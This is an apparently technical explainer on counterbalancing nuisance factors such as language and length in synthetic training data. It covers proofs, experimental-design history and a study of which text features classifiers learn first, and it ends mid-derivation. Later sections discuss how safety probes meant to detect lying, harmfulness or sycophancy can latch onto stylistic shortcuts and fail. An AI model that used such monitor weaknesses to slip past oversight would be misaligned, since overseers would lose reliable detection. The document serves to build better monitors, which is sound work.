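# Counterbalancing nuisance factors in synthetic training data to prevent shortcut learning

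## Shortcuts, nuisance factors and balanced training sets

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, and it can learn to use any feature that separates those examples, whether or not its designers intended it to. Counterbalancing a training set means giving every class the same number of examples within each combination of the incidental features that the classifier should ignore. Experimenters in agriculture and psychology developed the technique long before large neural networks existed. It has become practical for classifiers because generative models can now produce examples with the required combinations of features.

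Suppose a developer wants a classifier that tells computer code from prose, and collects 1,000 samples. All the code comes from Spanish-speaking programmers, who write their comments and variable names in Spanish, while all the prose is in English.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 500 | 0 |
| Prose | 0 | 500 |

A classifier can sort these samples perfectly by checking either whether the text is code or whether it is in Spanish, and nothing in the training data favors the first test. A classifier that learns the language test will label a Spanish short story as code and an English script as prose. Language models fine-tuned on this kind of data have classified by language.

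The *target property* is what the classifier should detect, here whether a text is code, and its values (code and prose) are the classes. Language is a *nuisance factor*, a feature that varies from example to example but should not affect the answer. Its *levels* are Spanish and English. A *cell* is a combination of one level from each nuisance factor. With language as the only factor, there are two cells, the two columns of the table. Adding length as a second factor, with the levels short and long, makes four. (Statisticians usually count the class as part of the cell, but leaving it out makes it simpler to state what balance requires.) A *shortcut* is a rule, such as "Spanish means code", that works on the training data because a nuisance factor is correlated with the class there, and fails where that correlation doesn't hold.

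Developers normally check a classifier by setting aside a random share of the data before training, say 200 of the 1,000 samples, and scoring the classifier on those. Here the 200 samples include no Spanish prose and no English code, because the collection contained none, so the two rules agree on every sample and get identical scores. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these images by shape, number of white pixels or position, and testing it on more images of the same kind would not show which it used. Such a test would expose a network that had merely memorised its training images, but exposing a shortcut requires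 a test set in which the nuisance factor no longer goes with the class.

More data from the same sources would not help either, since even ten million samples would leave the same two zeros in the table. Uneven counts can cause the same problem even when none of them is zero. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, the detector could predict pneumonia reasonably well, but it was less accurate on scans from hospitals it had never seen.

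### The same table, balanced

The remedy is to fill the empty boxes.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 250 | 250 |
| Prose | 250 | 250 |

Half of the Spanish samples are now prose, so the rule "Spanish means code" is right 500 times in 1,000, no better than chance. A set is *counterbalanced* if *n*(*y*, *c*) = *n*(*y′*, *c*) for any two classes *y* and *y′* and every cell *c* that the set uses, where *n*(*y*, *c*) is the number of training examples of class *y* in cell *c*.

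This definition does not require cells of equal size. A set with 400 English samples of each class and 100 Spanish samples of each class would satisfy it. The set also does not have to include every possible cell. A set with no German can be perfectly counterbalanced and still leave the classifier unprepared for German. Equal counts do not fix this shortfall in *coverage*, which is how many of the kinds of example encountered in use appear in the training set.

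In another respect the definition asks for more than people often check. Take language and length together:

| | Short Spanish | Long Spanish | Short English | Long English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Prose | 0 | 250 | 250 | 0 |

The set has 250 code samples and 250 prose samples in Spanish, and the same in English. The short and long samples are split equally between the classes too. This is *marginal balance*, equal class shares within each level of each factor taken singly. But each combination of language and length contains only one class, so a classifier can use the rule "short Spanish or long English means code" to sort all 1,000 samples correctly without detecting any features of code. A counterbalanced set of the same size would have 125 samples in each of the eight combinations of class, language and length.

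One way to counterbalance a training set is to build it from *matched pairs*, two examples that differ in class and are as alike as possible in everything else. Wu and Wei (2026) call these minimal pairs in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They turn a request for a printer that makes passable banknotes into a harmless one by replacing "twenty pound" with "stage money". Both members of a well-made pair fall in the same cell, so a set made only of such pairs is automatically counterbalanced, even for factors that nobody thought to list, provided the pairs hold those factors fixed. The words that change can still create a shortcut. If "stage" kept appearing in the harmless examples, a model could identify the class from that word alone.

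### Origins in experimental design

Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, whose odour varied with its colour, much as code and Spanish occur together in the first table. The apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

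The standard defence against this is to arrange the experiment so that the nuisance factor favours no treatment. NIST's *Randomized block designs*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the example of engineers who want to compare four dosages of a material implanted in silicon wafers. Because each furnace run differs a little from the last, they put one wafer of each dosage into each of three runs, so that whatever is peculiar to a run affects all four dosages alike. In such a design, NIST requires every level of the factor of interest to occur equally often with each level of the nuisance factor. The balanced table follows the same design, with class in place of dosage and language in place of furnace run.

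The word "counterbalanced" comes from psychology and education, where the concern is usually the order of treatments. In the example from OnlineStatBook's *Counterbalanced*, half the subjects do a visual reaction test first and half do an auditory one first, so that neither test always benefits or suffers from coming second. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), trace such designs to the "rotation experiments" that McCall described in 1923. They use a Latin square, in which four groups receive four treatments on four occasions, and each treatment occurs once in each group and once on each occasion. This takes 16 measurements, whereas crossing every treatment with every group and occasion would take 64.

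This saving has a drawback, which the table of short and long texts illustrates. A Latin square balances treatments against groups and against occasions, but each group receives only one treatment on each occasion. Campbell and Stanley warn that an apparent treatment effect could therefore be a complicated joint effect of group and occasion. The four-column table above is the smallest possible Latin square, laid out flat. *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research* (Richardson, 2018) recounts the psychologist Grant's 1948 objection that, in this two-by-two case, the data cannot separate the treatment effect from the interaction of rows and columns. The older usage of "counterbalanced" thus includes designs with only marginal balance, which is not enough for a training set because a neural network can easily learn the interaction.

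The stricter requirement that every class appear in every cell owes more to factorial design, in which the experimenter tests all combinations of two or more sets of treatments. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, describes an early example from 1852 in a barley field at Rothamsted, the English agricultural station. Mineral fertilisers ran in strips along the field and nitrogen treatments in strips across it, so the field contained every combination of the two. Yates credits the modern development to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1926 attacked the maxim that one should ask Nature a single question at a time, arguing that a single question often cannot be answered until another has been considered.

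The arithmetic of the table is the same in both cases, though the purposes differ. Fisher wanted to measure what a fertiliser does, alone and in combination with others. The maker of a training set already knows the label of every example and wants to remove a misleading clue from the data.

### What a generator adds

An experimenter can assign any dosage to any wafer, but a data collector can't choose a document's language, length and subject independently of its content. If hardly anyone has written the combination missing from the table, the collector must search for examples of it or discard examples from the fuller boxes until the counts match. A generative model gives the developer almost as much control as an experimenter has. The developer specifies the class and the levels together ("prose, Spanish, short"), requests 125 samples, and checks that the output matches the request.

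Rare combinations are often the important ones. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) used GPT-4 to write 33,100 samples for a classifier of sensitive documents, to cover all 51 subcategories at a usable level. It also created 3,000 dangerous documents that look safe and 2,500 safe ones that look dangerous. These belong in the two empty boxes of the first table, with "looks dangerous" as the nuisance factor.

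The main reason for using synthetic training data is that real examples are scarce. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, point out that the better developers train language models to be honest and harmless, the fewer natural examples of dishonest or harmful output remain for training a detector. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes a safety monitor for language models, open safety data cover a few common risks heavily and new or infrequent ones thinly, so the monitor's developers added synthetic examples. They also balanced safe and unsafe examples across the major risk categories, which is a step towards counterbalancing by category. Collisions and near-misses are also rare in real driving logs, as *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes, but a model steered towards hazardous scenes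 may generate physically implausible ones, or many variations on a few.

Synthetic examples also carry traces of how they were made, as human-written ones do. Crowdsourced language datasets contain surface patterns that correlate with the label, according to *UNMASK* (2026); in datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, negation is a familiar example. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) lists longer answers, more headings, particular formatting and recurring openings among the signs that distinguish one model's writing from another's, and some of this signal survives paraphrasing. The writer's identity is therefore a nuisance factor. If one model writes all the harmful examples and another model or a human writes all the harmless ones, a classifier can label every training example correctly just by identifying the writer.

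That arrangement arises easily because the scarce class is the one that needs generating. Deshpande and colleagues, for example, replace only the violating responses in their training data with generated ones, so generated text appears in only one class. They do track response length, a surface change that a detector could rely on. The instructions given to the generator can also leave a trace in the text. When McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, the model relied too heavily on particular words to convey the difference. They then had it invent situations first and write messages for each in varying tones, lengths, languages and styles. This variety helps with coverage but is not yet counterbalancing, because the tones and lengths could still be distributed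 unevenly between the classes.

### Probes and measures of success

McKenzie and colleagues were training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe adds very little computation, which makes it attractive for monitoring every conversation. One of the simplest probes is a logistic regression on the activations of a single layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The activations reflect the text's language, length and tone as well as the target property, so a probe can learn a shortcut, as any other classifier can.

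Researchers often score probes by *AUROC*, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If code is the positive class, a classifier that goes purely by language has an AUROC of 1 on the original collection of Spanish code and English prose. On the balanced collection its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. On a collection of English code and Spanish prose it is 0, because the classifier ranks every prose example above every code example. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted, which is a fairly strong hint that the classifier is using a shortcut.

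Average accuracy can hide the same failure. On a test set with 450 samples each of Spanish code and English prose, but only 50 each of Spanish prose and English code, the language rule gets 90 per cent right. Yet it has zero *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and nuisance level where the classifier does worst.

*Transfer* is performance on data from a source other than the one that supplied the training set. It is a pressing concern with synthetic data. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), a paper from Apple, notes that synthetic data are easier to produce and label than real data but may lack their complexity and noise. A high score on held-out examples from the same generator is not evidence of transfer. McKenzie and colleagues therefore trained on messages generated by GPT-4o and tested on datasets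 from other sources, most of them natural text, including medical records and conversations about mental health.

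## Why equal class shares in every combination remove a shortcut

Suppose that code makes up the same share of the examples in every cell of a training set. Write *Y* for the class, *C* for the cell and π for that share, so that P(*Y* = code | *C* = *c*) = π for every cell *c*. A shortcut that uses only the nuisance factors is some function *g* of the cell, such as "is it Spanish?" or "is it short Spanish or long English?". Each value *v* of *g* picks out a group of cells, and the share of code in the group is an average over those cells, weighted by their sizes:

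P(code | *g*(*C*) = *v*) = Σ P(*c* | *g*(*C*) = *v*) × P(code | *c*) = Σ P(*c* | *g*(*C*) = *v*) × π = π

The weights add up to 1, so the weighted average of identical numbers is that same number. The probability of code given the rule's output is therefore the base rate, however complicated the rule is, so the rule can do no better than always guessing the more common class.

The cells therefore have the same distribution within each class. Any score computed from the cell alone then has the same distribution over positive and negative examples, so its AUROC is 0.5. An imperfect sign of a nuisance factor, such as accented letters as a sign of Spanish, also carries no information about the class if it depends only on the cell and on chance events unrelated to the class.

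The proof requires only that each class's share be the same in every combination. A set with 300 code and 100 prose samples in English, and 30 code and 10 prose samples in Spanish, is 75 per cent code in both languages. Knowing the language therefore doesn't help predict the class, although a classifier that always answers "code" is right three times in four. Counterbalancing is the special case in which two classes get half each. A rule that always gives the same answer then scores 50 per cent instead of 75, which makes reliance on it easier to spot. However, the developer has to correct for the true base rate if the classes are not equally common in use.

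### Balancing one factor at a time

Marginal balance does not satisfy the condition. The extreme case, in which each combination of language and length contained only one class, would be hard to miss in a table of counts. A milder version is more likely to slip through:

| | Short Spanish | Long Spanish | Short English | Long English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Prose | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

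Spanish texts, English texts, short texts and long texts each include 50 code and 50 prose samples, so the data meets separate quotas for each language and each length. Yet a rule that labels short Spanish and long English texts as code, and the rest as prose, is right for 160 of the 200 samples, or 80 per cent. The class starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Within each combination of language and length the classes split 80 to 20, which leaves about 0.72 bits. Language and length together therefore provide about 0.28 bits of information about the class, although neither provides any alone.

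Checking each factor separately will not reveal this shortcut, because neither language nor length alone correlates with the class. A logistic regression with the two as separate inputs would give both a weight of zero. To reach 80 per cent accuracy, it needs their product as a third input. A neural network can learn to compute that product, and a linear probe can use it if the language model's activations already encode it. More generally, with *k* two-level factors, a dataset can be perfectly balanced for every group of *k* − 1 factors while all *k* together determine the class, so a design that balances only small sets of factors can still leave a shortcut.

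### From cells to whole inputs

So far the shortcut has been a function of the cell, but a classifier receives a text or an image in which signs of the class and signs of the nuisance factors occur together. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, work out what balance achieves in that situation. They consider a family of distributions over the class *y*, the nuisance *z* and the input *x*:

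*p*_D(*y*, *z*, *x*) = *p*(*y*) × *p*_D(*z* | *y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*, *z*)

*z* can stand for several factors at once, and its values are then the cells. Members of the family differ only in how often each nuisance level occurs with each class, which is the part marked by the subscript D. Most code at one company may have Spanish comments and hardly any at another, but code with Spanish comments looks the same at both. The base rate *p*(*y*) stays fixed, and every level must have some chance of occurring with every class.

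A classifier trained on one member learns the relationship between nuisance and class that holds there. On another member it can do worse than a predictor that ignores the input and always gives the base rate. (Puli and colleagues measure performance by the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, which punishes confident mistakes heavily.)

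Their remedy starts from the *nuisance-randomized distribution*:

*p*⊥(*y*, *z*, *x*) = *p*(*y*) × *p*(*z*) × *p*(*x* | *y*, *z*)

The nuisance no longer depends on the class, which is the condition of constant shares stated for unlimited data. Puli and colleagues use the training set's frequencies for *p*(*z*), but they prove that their guarantees hold for any *p*(*z*) that gives every level a nonzero probability. This agrees with the definition of counterbalancing, which lets cells differ in size.

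Training on balanced data is enough to remove the shortcut in the simplest case, where each feature of the input depends on the class or on the nuisance but never on both. The nuisance features then carry no information about the class, so the best predictor does not use them. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives two more general conditions. Some part of the input must be unrelated to the nuisance among examples of the same class, and once that part is known, the rest of the input must add no information about the class in the balanced data. If both conditions hold, the best predictor on balanced data is also the best on every member of the family, with the same average error on each.

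They tested a case that meets the condition, using images of handwritten digits with the top of each replaced by red or blue noise. They trained networks to tell low digits from high ones. When colour was strongly correlated with class in training, the networks got 72 per cent right on test images without that correlation, and their worst-group accuracy was 38 per cent. Training on balanced data raised these figures to 88 and 84 per cent. Colour could almost always be decoded from the internal representation of the first networks, but only at chance level from that of the balanced networks. The balanced networks had apparently stopped encoding colour, rather than just giving it less weight.

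For inputs that do not divide so neatly, Puli and colleagues introduce *uncorrelating representations*. A representation *r*(*x*) is any summary of the input, such as a few of its features or the output of a network's last layer. It is uncorrelating if, in the nuisance-randomized distribution, the nuisance adds nothing about the class once *r*(*x*) is known. In that case the prediction can be calculated at any single nuisance level *z′*:

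*p*⊥(*y* | *r*(*x*)) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*r*(*x*) | *y*, *z′*) / Σ *p*(*y″*) *p*(*r*(*x*) | *y″*, *z′*), with the sum over all classes *y″*

The right-hand side is the same for every member of the family, because the term that varies, *p*_D(*z* | *y*), has dropped out. Puli and colleagues derive from this that the predictor's performance on any member equals that of the base rate plus a term that is never negative. The predictor may therefore be of little use in a given setting, but it cannot do worse than the base rate.

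An uncorrelating representation is maximally blocking if, once it and the nuisance are known, no other uncorrelating representation adds information about the class. Their Theorem 1 shows that such a representation performs at least as well as every other uncorrelating representation on every member of the family. It also carries the most information about the class in the nuisance-randomized distribution, and any uncorrelating representation that carries as much performs equally well. In their example of telling cows from penguins against grass or snow, the animal cut out from its background is maximally blocking. The number of legs would work just as well, because once it is known, nothing else about the animal helps to tell a cow from a penguin.

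A developer can therefore use balanced data alone to find the representation that will do best in unseen settings. However, the theorem only compares uncorrelating representations with one another. A classifier that exploits the nuisance may well score higher where the nuisance is still correlated with the class as it was in training.

### Generation as randomization

Puli and colleagues give two ways to obtain nuisance-randomized data. The first is to reweight the existing examples. The second is to train a generative model of *p*(*x* | *y*, *z*), draw a class and a nuisance level independently, and generate a matching example. A developer who asks a language model for "prose, Spanish, short", and makes the same number of requests for every class with that combination, is using the second method with quotas instead of random draws. The quotas make the balance exact. With 1,000 random draws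 over eight equally likely combinations, each count would typically differ from the expected 125 by about ten.

The other difference is where *p*(*x* | *y*, *z*) comes from. Puli and colleagues fit their generative model to the training data, whereas a language model's distribution depends on what it learned elsewhere about short Spanish prose. In both cases, the theory assumes that generated examples of a given class and cell have the same distribution as real ones, which equal counts don't ensure.

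The paper's experiments show how much depends on this assumption. In one, 90 per cent of the pneumonia X-rays in the training data came from one collection and 90 per cent of the healthy ones from another, and the test data reversed the pattern. A classifier trained on generated X-rays was right on 90 per cent of held-out generated images but 41 per cent of the real test images, where guessing would get 50 per cent. A classifier trained the ordinary way got 37 per cent on the real images. Classifiers trained on generated photographs of water birds and land birds also did no better than chance on real ones.

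Puli and colleagues suggest that the generated X-rays may have been of poor quality, or may have changed too little when the nuisance changed and the class stayed the same. The generators were image models trained on about 12,400 X-rays and 3,500 bird photographs, so the figures are a poor guide to what current language models can do. The second fault can still occur with a language model. If it writes texts of much the same length whether asked for long or short ones, the developer's table, which counts texts by the length requested, will be wrong about the data.

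The direction of causation also matters. A generator starts from a class and produces a text to fit it. Schrouff and colleagues find that their condition generally holds when the class causes the features in this way and its link with the nuisance is purely spurious. It usually fails when the text causes the label, as when readers rate a review as helpful. If another factor also raises ratings and is more common at one nuisance level, readers can rate reviews at that level as helpful despite weaker writing. Writing quality then differs between levels even among helpful reviews, and equalising the counts does not remove that difference.

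Schrouff and colleagues tried this with Amazon reviews, using altered spellings of common words as the nuisance factor. Worst-group accuracy was 9 per cent when they balanced only the two classes and 40 per cent when they balanced classes and spellings jointly. Joint balancing made accuracy more even across groups, but overall accuracy on test data with no link between spelling and rating rose only from 56 to 58 per cent.

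### Features that mix class and nuisance

In the collection of code and prose, the word "if" appears in code whatever language the comments are in, because most programming languages use English keywords. It also appears in English prose, but not in Spanish prose. For simplicity, we assume that it occurs in every code sample and every English prose sample. In a perfectly balanced set, two thirds of the samples with "if" are then code, and none of the samples without it are. A classifier that labels a sample as code whenever it contains "if" is right 75 per cent of the time, and all its mistakes are on English prose.

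The independence proof does not rule this out, because the presence of "if" depends on both language and class, not on language alone. Nor is it an uncorrelating representation. Among samples that contain "if", all the Spanish ones are code, while the English ones are evenly split between code and prose. The word's predictive value also changes with the setting. It identifies code perfectly if all the prose is in Spanish and is useless if all the prose is in English. Schrouff and colleagues describe the abstract version, a feature that is present when either the class or the nuisance is positive. On balanced data, the best prediction from that feature averages 2/3 at one nuisance level and 1/3 at the other, even though the two levels contain equally many positives.

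They also built this problem into the digit images by making the colour of the noise depend on class and nuisance in the same either-or way. One of the colours then appeared with only one class, even though the set was balanced. The networks reached 90 per cent accuracy on data like their training set, but only 67 per cent on test images without this entanglement, with a worst-group accuracy of zero. This test is harsher than Puli and colleagues' family allows, because it changed how the images were made as well as the frequencies.

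Puli and colleagues' own example stays within the family, and it is simple enough to solve exactly. It has a numerical target in place of a class. N(*m*, *v*) denotes a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*:

*y* ~ N(0, 1), *z* ~ N(*ay*, 0.5), *x*₁ ~ N(*y* − *z*, 1.5), *x*₂ ~ N(*y* + *z*, 0.5)

The number *a* sets how the nuisance goes with the target, and *a* = 0 makes them independent. In that case *x*₁ has variance 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3 and *x*₂ has variance 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Their covariance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and each has covariance 1 with *y*. The best linear weights therefore solve 3*w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂ = 1 and 0.5*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 1, which gives *w*₁ ≈ 0.26 and *w*₂ ≈ 0.43. (The paper's appendix has 0.2 and 0.4, because it treats as independent two noise terms that both contain the randomness in *z*.)

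Since *z* enters *x*₁ with a minus sign and *x*₂ with a plus sign, it cancels only if their weights are equal. But *x*₂ is less noisy and should get more weight, so the prediction still moves by 0.43 − 0.26 ≈ 0.17 for every unit of *z*, even though the nuisance and target are independent. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is free of *z*, and it is the uncorrelating representation that Puli and colleagues recommend here. The table gives the mean squared error of three predictors as the relationship between nuisance and target changes. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

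| Predictor | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0 | *a* = −1 | *a* = −2 | *a* = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to data with *a* = 1 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 1.36 | 3.10 |
| Best fit to independent data (*a* = 0) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 1.21 |
| Best fit using only *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Balance removes much of the damage, but in the last column the balanced predictor is still worse than no predictor at all. By Puli and colleagues' stricter measure, it does worse than the base rate once *a* is below about −2.1 or above about 5.6 (their appendix gives these limits as −1 and 5). The predictor that uses only the sum avoids this damage but does slightly worse on the balanced data, with an error of 0.33 against 0.30.

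For this reason, their method adds a second step after balancing, which trains a representation on the balanced data with a penalty for any remaining dependence on the nuisance. A developer who counterbalances and then trains in the ordinary way skips this step, and so assumes that the input contains class features free enough of the nuisance to make features that mix the two unnecessary.

### When the target feature is perfect

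That bet looks safe for code and prose, which differ so much that some property of the text probably determines the class by itself. Once that property is known, neither language nor the word "if" can improve the prediction, so the ideal predictor ignores both, even in an unbalanced set. It is therefore puzzling that classifiers learn shortcuts in such cases.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trace shortcut learning to ordinary training. When many classifiers fit the training data perfectly, the data alone cannot determine which one training will produce. For a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the usual logarithmic loss, earlier work had shown that the weights approach the direction of the *max-margin* solution. With classes coded as +1 and −1, an example's margin is its class multiplied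 by the classifier's output. The max-margin solution is the smallest set of weights (by sum of squares) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and the smallest such set is not necessarily the right one.

In Puli and colleagues' model, a target feature always equals the class, *y* = ±1, and a shortcut usually equals the class but is scaled up by a factor *B*. The remaining inputs are noise. To reach a margin of 1 using only the target feature, the classifier needs a weight of 1, which gives a squared weight of 1. With *B* = 10, the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, which gives a squared weight of 0.01. The shortcut misclassifies the few examples where it disagrees with the class, called the leftover group, but the classifier can memorise those from their noise. With ten leftover examples among a thousand and about a thousand noise inputs, a rough calculation puts the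 sum of squared weights for the shortcut and memorisation below 0.2. The max-margin solution minimises this sum, so it relies more on the shortcut than on the target feature, even though the target feature is never wrong.

In one simulation, 1,000 training examples had 300 inputs each, and the shortcut agreed with the class 90 per cent of the time. The classifier fitted the training set perfectly. On test data where the shortcut agreed only 10 per cent of the time, it got fewer than 40 per cent right, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

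The theorem behind this applies to a linear classifier when the shortcut is sufficiently scaled up, the noise has many dimensions relative to the size of the leftover group, and that group makes up less than a tenth of a sufficiently large training set. Under these conditions, the classifier will, with high probability, depend more on the shortcut than on the target feature. The theorem does not require the classifier to have more weights than there are training examples. In a balanced set, the leftover group is half the data, so the theorem does not apply, and showing what balance does requires another argument.

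Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) observed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples, presumably because larger samples contain more hard cases. If the shortcut correctly classifies the majority of examples, where it matches the class, the target features only have to fit the minority, which takes much smaller weights. Let *R* be the size of the target-feature weights needed to fit the minority, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight on a shortcut coded as ±1 is at most 1/*R* − 1. As the correlation between shortcut and class disappears, the minority grows to half the data, *R* approaches 1 and the limit on the shortcut's weight approaches zero.

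Equal counts alone may leave *R* a little below 1, since half the examples can still be easier to fit than all of them. If every example appears once with each value of the shortcut and nothing else changes, the shortcut's weight is exactly zero. Reversing the sign of that weight would give another solution of the same size that fits the data equally well, but the max-margin solution is unique, so the weight must equal its own negative. Generators can approximate this by writing the same content in both languages.

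Balance also helps because training time is finite. Nagarajan and colleagues consider a data set so simple that the max-margin solution gives the shortcut no weight, even when the shortcut agrees with the class with a probability *p* well above one half. But the first step of gradient descent still changes the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2*p* − 1, which is 0.8 for *p* = 0.9 and zero for balanced data. Later steps remove this weight extremely slowly, at a rate that depends on the logarithm of the training time.

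To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that agreed with its class and one with a shortcut that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication added no new images, so the max-margin problem was unchanged, yet the networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the shortcut. Because only the proportions differed, this is unusually direct evidence that balance itself matters.

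These proofs cover only linear classifiers and a shortcut with two values, and they exclude the mixed features of the previous examples. An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues shows what can go wrong outside those limits. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and a minority green, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they tinted all the test images green, a standard image network lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. They traced the failure to a relationship, invisible to the eye, between the animal and the difference between two colour channels. Counting cats and dogs under each tint would not have revealed it. Constant class shares make a listed factor uninformative, but they do not ensure that the classifier has learned enough from a rare cell or that the list includes every feature that matters.

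Schrouff and colleagues tested what happens when balancing leaves out a nuisance factor. They added a green cross to the top left or top right of their digit images, made its position correlate with both the class and the noise colour, and balanced the training set for noise colour only. On test images where neither cue was correlated with the class, accuracy was 65 per cent and worst-group accuracy was 56 per cent, compared with 88 and 84 per cent when noise colour was the only nuisance factor.

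## Choosing which nuisance factors to balance

Every two-level factor added to a counterbalanced set doubles the number of cells, so three factors make 8 cells and ten make 1,024. With two classes and 20 examples of each class per cell, ten factors require about 41,000 texts. Texts vary in more than ten ways, so the developer has to leave most factors out. Engineers face the same problem with manufacturing processes. NIST's *Process Improvement*, from the same handbook as the wafer example, describes their usual solution, a screening experiment that narrows many candidate factors to between two and five.

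The danger of a nuisance factor depends on how reliably it indicates the class and how easily a model can extract it from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these properties *predictivity* and *availability*. In that paper, neural networks preferred the less predictive of two features when its scale was large enough, as in Puli and colleagues' model of a scaled-up shortcut. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network also gave the larger shape more weight than an ideal classifier would, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide to the class.

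A developer can measure this dependence in an existing classifier by removing a suspected cue and checking how the prediction changes. *UNMASK* does this for MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. Removing word overlap between the sentences lowered the predicted probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 percentage points. Six cues affected both network types tested, and three more affected only one, so the factors worth balancing depend partly on the classifier.

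### Contests between pairs of features

A developer planning a new training set would like to know which factors a classifier is likely to pick up. In 2026, researchers tried to measure this for 37 binary features of text. These included language, capital letters, hedging, emotional tone, medical subject matter, lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and inserted strings of random characters.

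They set up contests between two features at a time. For language against code, they trained a classifier only on Spanish code and English prose, then tested it on the two held-out combinations, Spanish prose and English code, where the two features predict different labels. The 37 features form 666 pairs, and 663 of these allowed all four combinations. They ran each of those pairs with the correlation in both directions (for example, also training on English code and Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests.

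Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each feature separately. A short program made mechanical changes such as leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits ("l3375p34k"). The researchers then trained three classifiers per contest, all based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. One was a fine-tuned copy of the whole model. The other two were probes, one on activations averaged over the passage and one on activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

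The outcome of a contest is a margin. For features *A* and *B*,

*D*(*A*, *B*) = ½ [*L*(first held-out cell) + *L*(second held-out cell)]

where *L* is the average log-odds that the classifier gives to the label *A* implies over the label *B* implies. The researchers then looked for one number per feature, its *strength* *s*, such that *D*(*A*, *B*) ≈ *s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*). Chess ratings work in the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting the result. A difference of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of the stronger feature's label.

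A single strength value for each feature predicted the results well. The researchers fitted these values with one pair left out, then predicted that pair's margin. The predictions explained 74 per cent of the variance in margins for fine-tuning and 85 per cent for probes, and were right about the winner in 92.4 and 96.5 per cent of pairs, respectively. Differences in length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner barely better than chance.

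Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features, and both alter nearly every word of a passage. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, the classifier labelled a flat-toned passage about the tides "not emotional", although every sentence in it was false. Anyone building a lie detector should therefore assume that it can learn almost any stylistic difference between the honest and dishonest examples instead of learning to detect lying.

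Exaggerating the weaker feature shifted the probes' margins by only 0.22 on average, when those margins were often 5 to 20, and changed which feature won in just one of 663 comparisons. In fine-tuned models, the margins shifted by about 3.7, which was enough to reverse 58 per cent of the near-ties but none of the comparisons with large margins.

The probe ranking was almost the same on four other models of up to 32 billion parameters, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on a sample of 100 pairs. The fine-tuning rankings agreed less closely, at 0.82 to 0.92. When fine-tuned, Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, learned harmfulness much more readily than the small model did, and the other safety-related features somewhat more readily, while probes gained less from the larger model.

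### Why naming the target helps fine-tuning more than probes

One remedy is to describe the intended feature in the prompt and tell the model to ignore everything else. When the researchers tried this, fine-tuned models relied more on that feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where they had favoured a different one. On the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even for lying. The instruction barely affected the probe that averaged over the passage, although the passage came later in the prompt and its activations could have reflected the instruction.

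The geometry of a probe explains most of this. Suppose that, relative to the overall average, Spanish shifts the activations by a vector **a** and English by −**a**, while code shifts them by **b** and prose by −**b**. Spanish code is then centred on **a** + **b** and English prose on −(**a** + **b**). A linear probe with a strong penalty on large weights points roughly along the line between the two centres. Spanish prose lies at **a** − **b**, so its score is

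(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|²

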